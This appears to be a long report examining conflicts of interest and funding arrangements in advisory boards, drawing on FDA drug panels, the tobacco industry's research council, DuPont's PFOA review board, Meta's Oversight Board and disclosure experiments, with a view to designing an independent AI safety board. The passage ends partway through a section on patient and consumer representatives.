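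A 2020 BMJ review by Nejstgaard and colleagues looked beyond the FDA, covering clinical guidelines and opinion articles as well as advisory committee reports. Across all documents, financial conflicts were associated with a 26% higher likelihood of a favourable recommendation (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%). For committee reports alone, the estimate was 20%, with an interval that just included no effect. Most of this evidence is consistent with a modest average bias that is stronger among members tied only to the sponsor.

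### What a modest bias does to a panel's verdict

The change in probability implied by an odds ratio of 1.49 depends on the starting probability. If a member with no ties has a 60% chance of voting for a drug, the odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.49 gives odds of 2.235, which is a probability of 2.235 ÷ 3.235, or about 69%. In this example, a financial tie only to the sponsor is associated with a nine-percentage-point higher chance of voting yes.

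On a panel of 12, a majority needs at least seven votes. If nobody has ties and each member has a 60% chance of voting yes, the chance of a majority for the drug is about 66.5%. If three of the 12 have ties only to the sponsor, it rises to about 72.4%, which would change the verdict at about six meetings in every hundred. If the three had instead served on the sponsor's advisory board, the odds ratio of 4.97 would give each an 88% chance of voting yes, and the panel would back the drug about 84% of the time.

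The calculation assumes that the ties cause the difference in votes, nobody abstains, the ratio is the same for all three members and everyone decides independently. The last assumption is false, because members discuss the drug before they vote. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses meeting transcripts to model FDA panels and finds that deliberation makes their decisions significantly more accurate. Discussion might therefore correct a biased member's errors, but it could also spread the bias if colleagues respect that member. The true effect could be smaller or larger than six meetings in a hundred.

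Whether ties change the outcome also depends heavily on how close the vote is. If members without ties had a 90% chance of voting yes, the panel would back the drug more than 99.9% of the time with or without the three ties. This helps reconcile Pham-Kanter's result with the finding that excluding members rarely changes an outcome. A few biased members could decide a vote as close as the peptide panel's 8–6, but they could not have decided the 79 unanimous votes among the 172 that Ackerley and colleagues analysed.

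### Payments after the vote

These studies all classify members by ties they had declared by the time of the meeting. In a 2018 investigation for Science, Charles Piller looked at what companies paid advisers afterwards. He used federal records of company payments from 2013 to 2016 to check 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. Forty of the doctors received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had backed, or from competing firms. Twenty-six of those 40 received more than $100,000, including seven who received more than $1 million.

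In 2010, an FDA panel voted 7–1 in favor of Brilinta, AstraZeneca's drug for preventing blood clots. The FDA mentioned no conflicts among the voters. All four doctors on the panel later received money from AstraZeneca or from firms with similar drugs. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist, received more than $200,000 from these companies for travel, fees and consulting, and AstraZeneca declared nearly $2 million in research funding linked to him. Halperin said the research money went to Duke University for a study whose data monitoring committee he chaired. He said the prospect of payments had not influenced his vote, but agreed that expecting future rewards could bias advisers.

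The investigation found that many advisers later took money from the industry, but it could not show that they received it because of favourable votes. Companies and the FDA both seek out leading cardiologists, so many advisers might have been paid even if they had voted no or never served. To test this, researchers would need to compare later payments to members who voted for and against the same drug. Brilinta's panel had only one dissenter, but panels with closer votes could allow that comparison. The payment records also start in 2013, years after some of the votes.

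Advisers could also respond to a reward that nobody has promised. Carl Elliott, a medical ethicist at the University of Minnesota, called this "postponing your reward". Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who has studied conflicts in drug approvals, said that even without a deal it is in advisers' interest to "play nice" with companies that can help their careers. An adviser might vote with this in mind and never be paid. Payment records would not show that bias, and they also include many payments unrelated to a vote.

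Science also found earlier ties that the FDA had not announced. Of the 17 doctors who later received the most money, 11 had acknowledged support from competitors of a drug they reviewed, in journal articles published around the time they served. Five of the 11 had also acknowledged support from the drug's maker. The FDA can issue a waiver that lets a member take part despite a conflict, but it issued none for these ties. Either the members had not declared the ties or the agency had judged them harmless. The agency would not discuss individual cases. If such gaps are common, researchers have counted some members with ties as having none, which would probably make the difference in voting between the two groups look smaller than it is.

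The FDA told Science that advisers must disclose any "prospective employer" but not payments they anticipate. Some medical organisations go further and ask people who write clinical guidelines to avoid financial relationships with affected companies for a period afterwards. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, said a ban on later payments to advisers would have "thorny aspects" but was worth discussing, even at the risk of losing some experts.

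### Whether excluding members with ties costs expertise

The main objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules is that they can exclude experts a panel needs. In 2005, an FDA panel considered whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, was toxic to the heart and blood vessels. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest, according to Lurie and colleagues. A panel without financial bias may still miss a danger that a specialist would have noticed.

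McComas (2005) reports in *Conflicted scientists* that FDA advisers often seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. The advisers have a stake in the conflict rules, though, because some of them could lose their seats if the rules were stricter.

A 2007 law that capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant offers a more direct test. Cooper and Golec found that after the law, members' average expertise fell sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval. The law's supporters had worried about too many approvals and wanted fewer. But other things may have changed in the same years, such as the mix of drugs the FDA sent to its committees, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate their effects from the law's.

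Golec has also argued that exclusion brings few benefits to offset this loss. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that panel meetings had weak or insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies involved, which would mean that members who own shares have little at stake. But *FDA Advisory Committees*, a 2015 report by Golec and James Cooper, concluded that investors are good at predicting what panels will recommend. If so, prices may barely move at a meeting even when the approval is worth a great deal. Share prices are also a poor guide to the value of a consulting contract or a research grant.

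The same report compared members' votes with the FDA's final decisions. Members with conflicts were around 40% less likely than their colleagues to disagree with an FDA approval, which Golec and Cooper took as a sign that excluding them could make panels worse. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because a member who always voted yes would never disagree with an approval, and because the FDA considers the panel's vote when it decides.

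Experts without conflicts also appear to be more numerous than the objection implies. Lurie and colleagues found that conflict rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, and that seven of the 16 committees had rates of 20% or less. *Science* found that 47 of 118 advisers, including 11 federal scientists, took less than $800 from drug companies after serving. Elliott argued that many more experts would give up industry money for the prestige of a seat if the FDA made them choose. The European Medicines Agency already bars advisers with current ties to companies whose products are under review, and prohibits or limits participation for at least three years after a tie ends.

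The FDA's recent experience supports the same conclusion. Congress lifted the cap on waivers in 2012, but they remained rare, with fewer than 4% of participants having one in each year from 2015 to 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). GAO also examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, from 2018 to 2025. Across 496 invitations, there were 15 recusals and one waiver, for a member who owned shares in two competing firms. So the FDA can fill these panels almost entirely with people who have no disqualifying conflict. The figures do not measure how good those people are, or how many better-qualified experts the agency never invited because of their ties.

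How much expertise a board loses by excluding people with financial ties probably depends on the field. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the FDA's cancer drug committee received 24 conflict-of-interest waivers, more than any other drug committee, while nine of the others received none. AI safety may be closer to cancer medicine, because many of the people who know advanced models best work for the labs or depend on them for funding or access.

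A panel can keep some of a specialist's knowledge without giving the specialist a vote. The FDA can grant a limited waiver, which lets a member join the discussion but not vote. If it had done this for the ten advisers with financial ties at the 2005 painkiller meeting, and the others had voted as they did, the panel would have recommended against both Bextra and Vioxx after hearing from the ten. The ten could still have swayed the other members, who would have needed to know about the ties before the discussion began.

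## Who pays for the board

A board needs money even if none of its members has a financial tie to the sponsor. Members usually expect a fee for their time, and the board also has to pay for staff, travel, legal advice and sometimes its own research. A modest fixed fee gives a company little hold over a professor with a good salary elsewhere. Funding for running costs matters to every member, including those who serve unpaid, because the board cannot work without it.

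Whoever controls a board's budget can steer it without giving it instructions, most simply by funding some work and not other work. A lab might fund a study of how its chatbot affects schoolchildren but not a study of whether to train its next model. The board's members would report the first study honestly, but the public would learn nothing from them about the question the lab wanted to avoid.

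The need to renew funding can also make a board more cautious. Suppose a board has eight staff and the company sets its budget every December. In October, members finish a harsh report, and the chair guesses that publishing it would raise the chance of losing the budget from 5% to 20%. Although nobody at the company has threatened anything, the chair knows the eight people whose jobs are at risk and may delay the report until January or soften its summary.

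Staff also have influence, because most members serve part-time, read the papers that staff select, and often sign opinions that staff have drafted. If the staff are company employees on loan, their promotions still depend on managers whose work the board reviews. Members may also hope for later consulting work, as some of the FDA's drug advisers may have done, and a whole board can similarly hope for renewed funding when its current funding is about to end.

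### The tobacco industry's scientific board

In late 1953, American cigarette makers faced growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* reports that the firm advised them to say more research was needed instead of denying the findings. On its advice, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. In January 1954, they announced it in newspapers across the country and promised an advisory board of "scientists disinterested in the cigarette industry".

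The Scientific Advisory Board reviewed grant applications from university researchers, and its members were respected scientists. The Minnesota Daily reported in 1998 that the University of Minnesota alone had conducted millions of dollars' worth of studies for the council, starting in 1956. The industry assured the public that grant holders had "complete scientific freedom" and that neither the board nor the committee tried to influence their projects.

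SourceWatch's wiki entry *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes this assurance and calls it partly true but misleading. It argues that the companies had no need to interfere if they picked friendly scientists who depended on their grants. A 1991 survey by Michael Cummings and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that explanation. They wrote to scientists whom the council had funded in 1989, and most who replied believed that smoking was an addiction that caused serious and often fatal diseases.

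So the industry had paid these scientists to work on other questions without buying their opinions. The historian Allan Brandt describes a grant programme that concentrated on the basic biology of cancer and other diseases and did little to test whether cigarettes caused them. The US Surgeon General asked an advisory committee directly about smoking and health. That committee considered more than 7,000 published articles, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The tobacco board, by then ten years old, could have examined the same evidence, but the council wanted its members to judge grant applications.

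The council also funded "special projects" that bypassed its scientific board. The US Department of Justice (2003) argued in a court filing that lawyers recommended which of these projects to approve and that the companies followed their advice. The filing discussed the projects together with the industry's development of expert witnesses. It presented only the government's side, but in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler accepted much of its account and ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking. In 1995, Lisa Bero and colleagues had already described lawyers' control over outside research, using internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson.

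An outsider who knew about the scientific board could easily assume it had approved everything the council funded. This let the lawyers' projects benefit from the reputations of scientists who had never reviewed them.

The companies also benefited from the council's genuine research. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the industry hired scientists such as the cancer researcher Clarence Cook Little, who led the council's scientific programme, to give interviews insisting that nobody had proved cigarettes cause cancer. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, wrote in a memo to the institute's president that the strategy for nearly twenty years had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", while encouraging objective research, according to a passage from the court's opinion quoted by SourceWatch. Honest grant holders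 helped with this even if they thought smoking was deadly, because the companies could cite their continuing work as a sign that the question was still open.

The council closed after the companies settled lawsuits with the states in 1998. The members of its scientific board already seem to have judged grant applications freely, so better protection for the board would not have fixed the main problem. To fix it, the members would have needed the power to choose the research questions, review all the council's spending, and object publicly when the companies used their names.

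### DuPont's Epidemiology Review Board

DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The plant had released the chemical into the air and the Ohio River since the 1950s, contaminating local drinking water, according to the Vermont Department of Health's *PFOA Exposure & Health Studies*. DuPont paid for an Epidemiology Review Board, a group of outside experts who reviewed its studies of workers' health. David Wegman, a specialist in occupational injuries and illnesses, chaired the board.

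On January 11, 2005, DuPont announced the first results of a study of more than 1,000 workers at the plant. The headline of its news release was "To date, no human health effects known to be caused by PFOA". In the release, DuPont also said that the board had reviewed the results, and it listed the five universities where the members worked. The plant's manager repeated the health claim in a letter to employees.

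The board had reviewed the study but not the press release or the letter to employees, according to The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog. The blog summarised an investigation by Ken Ward of the *Charleston Gazette*, who had obtained the members' emails from the records of a lawsuit over another DuPont plant. Noah Seixas of the University of Washington was "a bit shocked" by the press statements, and Wegman was "quite uncomfortable" with them. Four members agreed that the letter was "somewhere between misleading and disingenuous".

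They had good reason to object. The study had found total cholesterol about 10% higher in some workers. DuPont said this applied only to those with the most PFOA in their blood. EHS Today reported that the company's chief medical officer, Sol Sax, expected no such association in the general public because their exposure was much lower. But Wegman wrote in an email that raised cholesterol "is certainly a health effect" and that workers at every level of exposure had significantly elevated values.

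DuPont's headline was hard to disprove because it referred to effects "known to be caused" by PFOA. The study could not show whether PFOA had raised the workers' cholesterol, so the company could call the statement accurate. A worker reading the manager's letter would probably have concluded that the chemical was safe.

It is unclear how forcefully the members put their objections to DuPont, because they made many of the comments privately to one another. Regardless, when the company released a study in October 2006 of deaths among 6,027 people who had worked at the plant, Sax again said there were no known health effects. DuPont again mentioned that outside scientists had reviewed the work, and its "overly certain" tone again troubled the members.

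The company stressed that these workers had lower death rates than the general population. This is weak reassurance, because people fit enough to hold a factory job tend to be healthier than average. The workers' death rate from diabetes was lower than in West Virginia or the United States, but slightly higher than among other DuPont workers, a statistically significant difference (Floor Daily's *DuPont Concludes Employee PFOA Study*). There were too few deaths to draw firm conclusions.

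The public learned of the members' concerns in 2007 because of the lawsuit. A separate group, the C8 Science Panel, later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including high cholesterol, kidney cancer and testicular cancer.

The Pump Handle's author asked whether it might be better for DuPont to have a board of excellent scientists than none, even if they could not control its announcements. This is a fair point, since Wegman and his colleagues may well have improved the studies, and DuPont could have replaced them with people who cared less. But DuPont also gained credibility by mentioning their review in public while leaving out their doubts. The members could have stopped this if they had had the right to approve any public mention of their review, even with DuPont still paying for the board.

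### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about the company's decisions to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or leave them up. It had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta pays for the board through a trust to keep the board's money separate from the company's budget.

Meta announced a $130 million contribution to the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and later added $150 million. Meta cannot take this money back, and the trust can use it only to fund, manage and oversee the board, as the board explains in *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board*. In 2024 Meta committed at least another $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

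The trustees approve the board's budget and formally appoint its members. Under the board's charter, they can remove a member for breaking its code of conduct but not for her decisions about content. A member who rules against Meta therefore does not depend on its managers for her pay or the rest of her term. The separation is incomplete, though, because Meta appoints the trustees.

Meta must carry out the board's decisions on individual posts, so the board is more than advisory in those cases. On wider policy, it can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer but can reject. The board published more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it received, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Dividing the $280 million by 200 gives $1.4 million per decision. This figure is crude because the money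 also supported hundreds of recommendations and the trust may not have spent it all.

By the board's count, Meta agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of the board's recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about the same share. That is a stronger claim, because a company can agree to a small part of a recommendation and ignore the rest.

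In January 2025, Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech without consulting the board. Michael McConnell, a co-chair, told Fortune (2025) that one of the changes "came as a surprise to us", although he and three colleagues had welcomed the stated aims of the overhaul the week before. In April, the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and urged it to assess the possible harms (Reuters, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). In its formal response, Meta did not commit to any substantive changes to the rules (Engadget, *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*). The trust had protected the board's ability to criticise the new policy, but it could not make Meta ask for advice or follow it.

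By April 2026, Meta had told members that it might stop paying for the board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. It had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff were preparing for another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases to the board.

On May 28, the board announced that Meta had promised enough extra money to fund the board's operations through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza said Meta would also keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations. The extra money came to $13 million, MediaPost reports. This is less than half the annual sum Meta promised in 2024, though the company had already paid part of its 2028 contribution.

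Finding other funders would make the board less dependent on Meta. Engadget reports that some AI companies had privately indicated they were open to working with it. Board members had also begun arguing publicly that AI companies need outside oversight, and several wrote in Tech Policy Press urging them to consider independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. The members have an obvious interest in this argument, though it could still be right.

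But the board cannot take on other companies unless Meta agrees to change the board's governing documents, and by April Meta had not agreed. Meta has a plausible commercial reason to hesitate, since it has briefed board members on the inner workings of its moderation systems and competes with the AI companies that might hire them. Still, the arrangement lets Meta, the board's main funder, threaten to leave while preventing the board from finding a replacement.

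So far, there is little sign that this has silenced the board. In October 2026, five months after the new funding, the Oversight Board condemned "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's handling of elections. It cited the removal of an Instagram account belonging to the No Kings protest movement and restrictions on the Brazilian president's advertising accounts. It also complained that Meta had still not published measures of how well its election safeguards work, which the board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

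The board has been willing to criticise potential clients too. In July it published tests of ten AI models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Gil (2026) reports in *Meta's Oversight Board Finds Top AI Models Are Hesitant to Criticize* that the models were less likely to criticise governments known for restricting political speech than the governments of freer countries. These examples are fairly good evidence of practical independence, although outsiders cannot see any criticism that members left out.

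### Comparing the ways to pay

Each common funding arrangement removes some of the pressure on a board and leaves other kinds in place.

| Arrangement | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment by the company | Very little, unless a contract guarantees the money for years | Renewal, choice of topics, control of staff, hopes of future work |
| Irrevocable trust | The threat to withdraw money already paid | Need for top-ups, limits on the trust's purpose, choice of trustees |
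| Industry-wide levy | One company's threat to stop paying | Interests that all the companies share, bargaining over the rate |
| University or other intermediary | Direct control over fees and staff | The intermediary's hope of another gift, the donor's choice of topic |

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay the board directly, and companies do this even where independence matters a great deal. Drug companies, for instance, usually pay the committees that monitor their clinical trials. A good contract can reduce the risk to the board's independence. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that an external board could be a separate non-profit or for-profit organisation that has a contract with the AI company. Such a contract could fix the budget for several years, let the board hire its own staff and require a long notice period.

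A trust gives stronger protection, but only while its money lasts. A trust earning 4% a year would need $750 million to pay the Oversight Board $30 million a year indefinitely. The first two contributions Meta announced total $280 million. An AI lab could endow a smaller board more easily, since one that costs $2 million a year would need $50 million at the same rate of return.

If a lab will not endow a board permanently, it can still pay years in advance. Suppose it funds the first five years at the outset and then pays each January for the year that begins five years later. A decision to stop paying would take five years to affect the board's work. Managers angry about one report could not quickly punish the people who wrote it, and many of those managers might have left before the money ran out.

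If the board's endowment consists of the lab's own shares, the board has a reason to want a higher share price, which might fall if the board recommended delaying a product. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes paying for labs' internal safety groups from a fund that does not depend on the company's continued growth. He points to the US Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest from government securities instead of asking Congress for money each year. An external board could do the same with a broad mix of investments.

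An industry-wide levy spreads the cost, so no single company can close the board by refusing to pay. But the Council for Tobacco Research was also funded by several companies, and pooling their money did not make it independent because they all wanted to sell cigarettes. AI labs may also share an interest in avoiding delays, even if they disagree about a rival's product. In an industry with only a few large companies, one might also pay 40% of the levy and have considerable influence over its size.

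A compulsory levy prevents firms from avoiding payment by leaving. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, charges fees to firms that must belong to it to do business with the public. In August 2026, the White House was reportedly reviewing a proposal for an AI regulator on this model. Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discuss the proposal in *Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi, and Kat Duffy on How to Design*. The same kind of fee could pay for an advisory board.

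Adding a funder with different interests may help more than adding another company. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets roughly half its core funding from the EPA and half from vehicle makers. Industry groups had challenged two studies linking fine particles to early deaths, and in 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed the studies' findings. One result doesn't prove that the institute is independent, but either funder would find it hard to influence the work without the other objecting.

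When a company pays board members through a university, they have a different employer, which puts some distance between them and the company. However, the university may want another gift, and the company can still choose the topic. According to Tobacco Tactics, Philip Morris paid to establish a centre for research on quitting smoking at Duke University, and the centre's director also sat on an advisory board for one of the company's own programmes. He therefore had a direct tie to the company despite the university's involvement.

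A court settlement can separate the payer from the work more completely. DuPont's money also funded the research that linked PFOA to disease, because residents near Washington Works had sued the company over their contaminated water. DuPont paid $107.6 million in the settlement, and much of that money went to health studies, according to a news story reproduced in *Taconic emails tracking PFOA news* (2024), a court exhibit. The residents' lawyers and DuPont jointly chose the three epidemiologists on the C8 Science Panel, who drew on data from nearly 70,000 people. Because of their findings, the company could have to spend more than $200 million on medical monitoring, according to the campaign group EWG.

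The Science Panel had several advantages over DuPont's own review board besides its funding. It had far more data, both sides had approved its members, and it reported its findings in public. This makes it hard to say how much the funding arrangement contributed. But DuPont had agreed to pay before anyone knew the results, and it could not cut the panel's budget when the results went against it.

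## What disclosing interests achieves

A board that depends on company money can at least tell the public about it. Disclosure is the usual response to a conflict of interest. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call its presence a "striking constant" across very different policies. It is easy and doesn't require anyone to give up a contract or a seat.

Disclosure could improve advice in three ways. Experts may turn down a tie if they know it will become public. Readers can give less weight to advice from someone with a stake in the outcome. The convener can use the information to keep an adviser out of a discussion or vote.

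### Whether people discount biased advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how people respond to a disclosed conflict in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The rest were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

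Estimators could earn $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, and less as their error grew. One group of advisers earned on the same scale. The others earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. Some of these advisers' suggestions had a note below them, in large bold type, telling the estimator about this incentive. Everyone received their earnings from one randomly chosen round, plus $7.50 for taking part.

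The jars held $18.16 on average. The table shows the average results Cain reports in his dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| Adviser's incentive | Advice | Estimate | Size of error | Estimator's earnings per round | Adviser's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 | $1.69 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 | $1.50 |
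| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advice by $4. The gap between advice and estimate grew by only about $2.50, which could have been due to chance. The estimators therefore did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their estimates were less accurate than those of estimators who did not know about the conflict. The estimators who knew also earned less, and their advisers earned more, although both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

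Advisers may exaggerate more after a disclosure because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain and colleagues call "moral licensing". Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Warning the students that someone was trying to push their answers up or down had no significant effect.

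The coin experiment had a flaw. The students tended to underestimate what the jars held, so ignoring inflated advice could make their estimates worse. Cain and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, where 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. This time the advisers had better information, stayed with the same estimator for all four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand.

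The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose this and $255,394 when they did. Estimators discounted the advice significantly after a disclosure, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But the advice given with a disclosure was worse, and disclosure affected the two sides' earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

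Disclosure can also make people feel more pressure to follow advice, even as they trust it less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found this in six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure*. For example, people who learn that an adviser will earn a commission if they follow her advice may feel awkward about denying her the money.

Other researchers have questioned how far such results apply outside the laboratory. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that experiments disagree and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is unrealistically obvious about lying. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but his point applies to safety panels. A cardiologist who has consulted for a drug's maker probably believes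 what she says about the drug, so there is no obvious lie for her colleagues to notice.

The experiments may still overstate the danger for an FDA panel. The agency's staff have the trial data and can judge an argument on its merits, whereas a student who has glimpsed a jar has little to go on except the advice. Panel members also speak in front of colleagues who can contradict them. Even so, agency staff would struggle to discount a vote accurately. The studies of FDA panels give only an uncertain estimate of the average difference between members with and without ties, so an official who learns that a member consulted for the sponsor still cannot tell how that member would otherwise have voted.

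### Whether disclosure deters ties

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers refuse the conflict of interest, which advisers in the coin and house experiments could not do. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled, while the people they advised saw only nine dots and earned $5 if they estimated the number of filled dots to within ten.

In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the estimate was too high. Disclosure again made the advice less accurate, with advisers overstating the number of dots by 92 on average when they had to disclose this incentive, compared with 29 when they did not.

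In the second experiment, 101 advisers could choose between earning $5 for an accurate estimate and $10 for one at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option created a conflict of interest, and 63% of advisers chose it without disclosure, compared with 33% when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to eight, and the share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who rejected the conflict and gave a reason mentioned ethics, and on average they earned less than those who accepted it.

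A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. In the voluntary group, every adviser who rejected the conflict chose to disclose that. However, the researchers told recipients when an adviser had not disclosed, and the public often isn't told.

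These advisers were giving up a few dollars, while a consulting contract can be worth tens of thousands. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure is a stronger deterrent when the payment is larger, because a large payment looks worse in public than a free pen. The evidence on drug companies' payments to doctors only partly supports this. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, summarise studies of laws that make such payments public. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that posted payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

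Disclosure seems to discourage ties that people can easily do without, but to do less about the lucrative ones that worry critics most. It also cannot deter a tie that comes with the job. If an AI lab pays its board members a fee, they can avoid that tie only by leaving, but they could still refuse the lab's shares or a separate consulting contract.

### What the FDA does with disclosures

When members disclose their interests to the convener, the convener can exclude those with conflicts, so nobody has to guess how far to discount their advice. The FDA screens advisers using a confidential form they fill in before each meeting, so outsiders can check the agency's decisions only if it explains them.

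The agency explains formal waivers quite well. At least 15 days before a meeting, it must publish the type and size of the member's interest and its reasons for allowing the member to take part. For the one waiver it granted to the opioid committees between 2018 and 2025, it publicly disclosed that the member's shares were worth between $25,000 and $50,000 and made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property.

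The FDA is much less open about "appearance issues", meaning interests or relationships that are not legal conflicts but could make a reasonable person doubt a member's impartiality. According to GAO, the FDA authorised members to take part despite such issues 123 times between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. It does not publish these authorisations, and officials say government ethics regulations generally prohibit it from doing so.

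A truthful announcement about conflicts of interest can still be misleading. At 16 of the 17 opioid committee meetings that GAO examined, officials announced that the FDA had granted no conflict-of-interest waivers. But the agency had issued seven appearance authorisations across the 17 meetings, at least three of them for meetings with a "no waivers" announcement. Someone in the audience at those meetings could easily have concluded that no member had a relevant tie.

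Ties that have ended are also hard to see. Hayes and Prasad (2018), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, note that the FDA does not routinely release information about members' past financial relationships. In 2019, the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it decides whether a member has a financial conflict, and by March 2026 it had not published a replacement.

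### Members of the public who testify

The FDA encourages members of the public who speak at its meetings to disclose financial interests, but does not require it. At the 17 opioid meetings, 109 of 137 presentations included a disclosure statement, most of which reported no relevant interest. The speakers in the other 28 may have had no interests or may have chosen not to mention them.

Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* describes the largest recent study of testimony at FDA drug advisory meetings. Leah Rand and colleagues examined 1,481 testimonies from 161 meetings on drug approvals between 2015 and 2023. Speakers disclosed a conflict of interest in 43% of the testimonies, and 82% supported approval. Speakers who disclosed a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug than those who disclosed none.

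Earlier studies found a much stronger link between speakers' financial conflicts and favourable testimony than Rand did, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1 in the review by Gentilini and colleagues. If Rand's 11% is a relative difference, roughly 87% of speakers with conflicts supported approval, compared with 78% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of only about 1.8.

Small samples may explain part of the gap. In *Financial conflicts of interest during meetings of the cardiovascular and renal drugs advisory committee*, Bertolino, Kinder and colleagues (2022) studied 88 speakers and estimated an odds ratio of 4.96 for favourable testimony from those with a conflict compared with those without (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 14.78). Of the speakers with a conflict, 86% testified in favour, and the odds ratio implies that about 55% of the rest did, so the paper is wrong to describe the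 first group as 4.96 times more likely to do so.

Speakers may favour a drug for reasons other than the company's money. Bertolino and colleagues found an even larger odds ratio, 13.05, for speakers who had the disease. Someone whose health improved in a trial has good reason to support the drug, so the company has an incentive to fly that person to the meeting. In Rand's study, 99% of patients and relatives with experience of the drug supported approval.

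Company-paid travel is among the most common conflicts that speakers disclose. In the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025), Rand points out that most patients cannot afford to travel to the FDA's headquarters in Maryland on a weekday. If companies stopped paying, the panel might hear mainly from people who live nearby or have money. The greater problem is that the panel rarely hears from patients whom the drug harmed or did not help, and knowing who paid for a speaker's flight does not tell the panel what those patients would have said. Hayes and Prasad suggest collecting video diaries during clinical trials and playing a random selection to the panel, which would directly address the selection of speakers.

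Some conflicts remain undisclosed. Penn LDI's *Conflict of Interest Among Public Speakers at FDA Advisory Committees* describes a study of the anaesthetics committee in which speakers disclosed conflicts in 22 of 112 appearances. The researchers found six more conflicts that predated the meeting and another 15 financial ties they could not date. Rand, one of the researchers, thinks undisclosed conflicts would make the true link between conflicts and favourable testimony stronger than the one she measured. Her study could not show whether any of the testimony changed a committee's vote.

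### Patient and consumer representatives

Patient and consumer representatives on the committee often have less visible ties than the scientists do. They seldom take money directly from a drug company, but many help run advocacy groups that do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings of 12 FDA drug committees between 2013 and 2022. The researchers searched for groups in which each representative was active in the year of the meeting, then checked whether those groups had drug-company donors.

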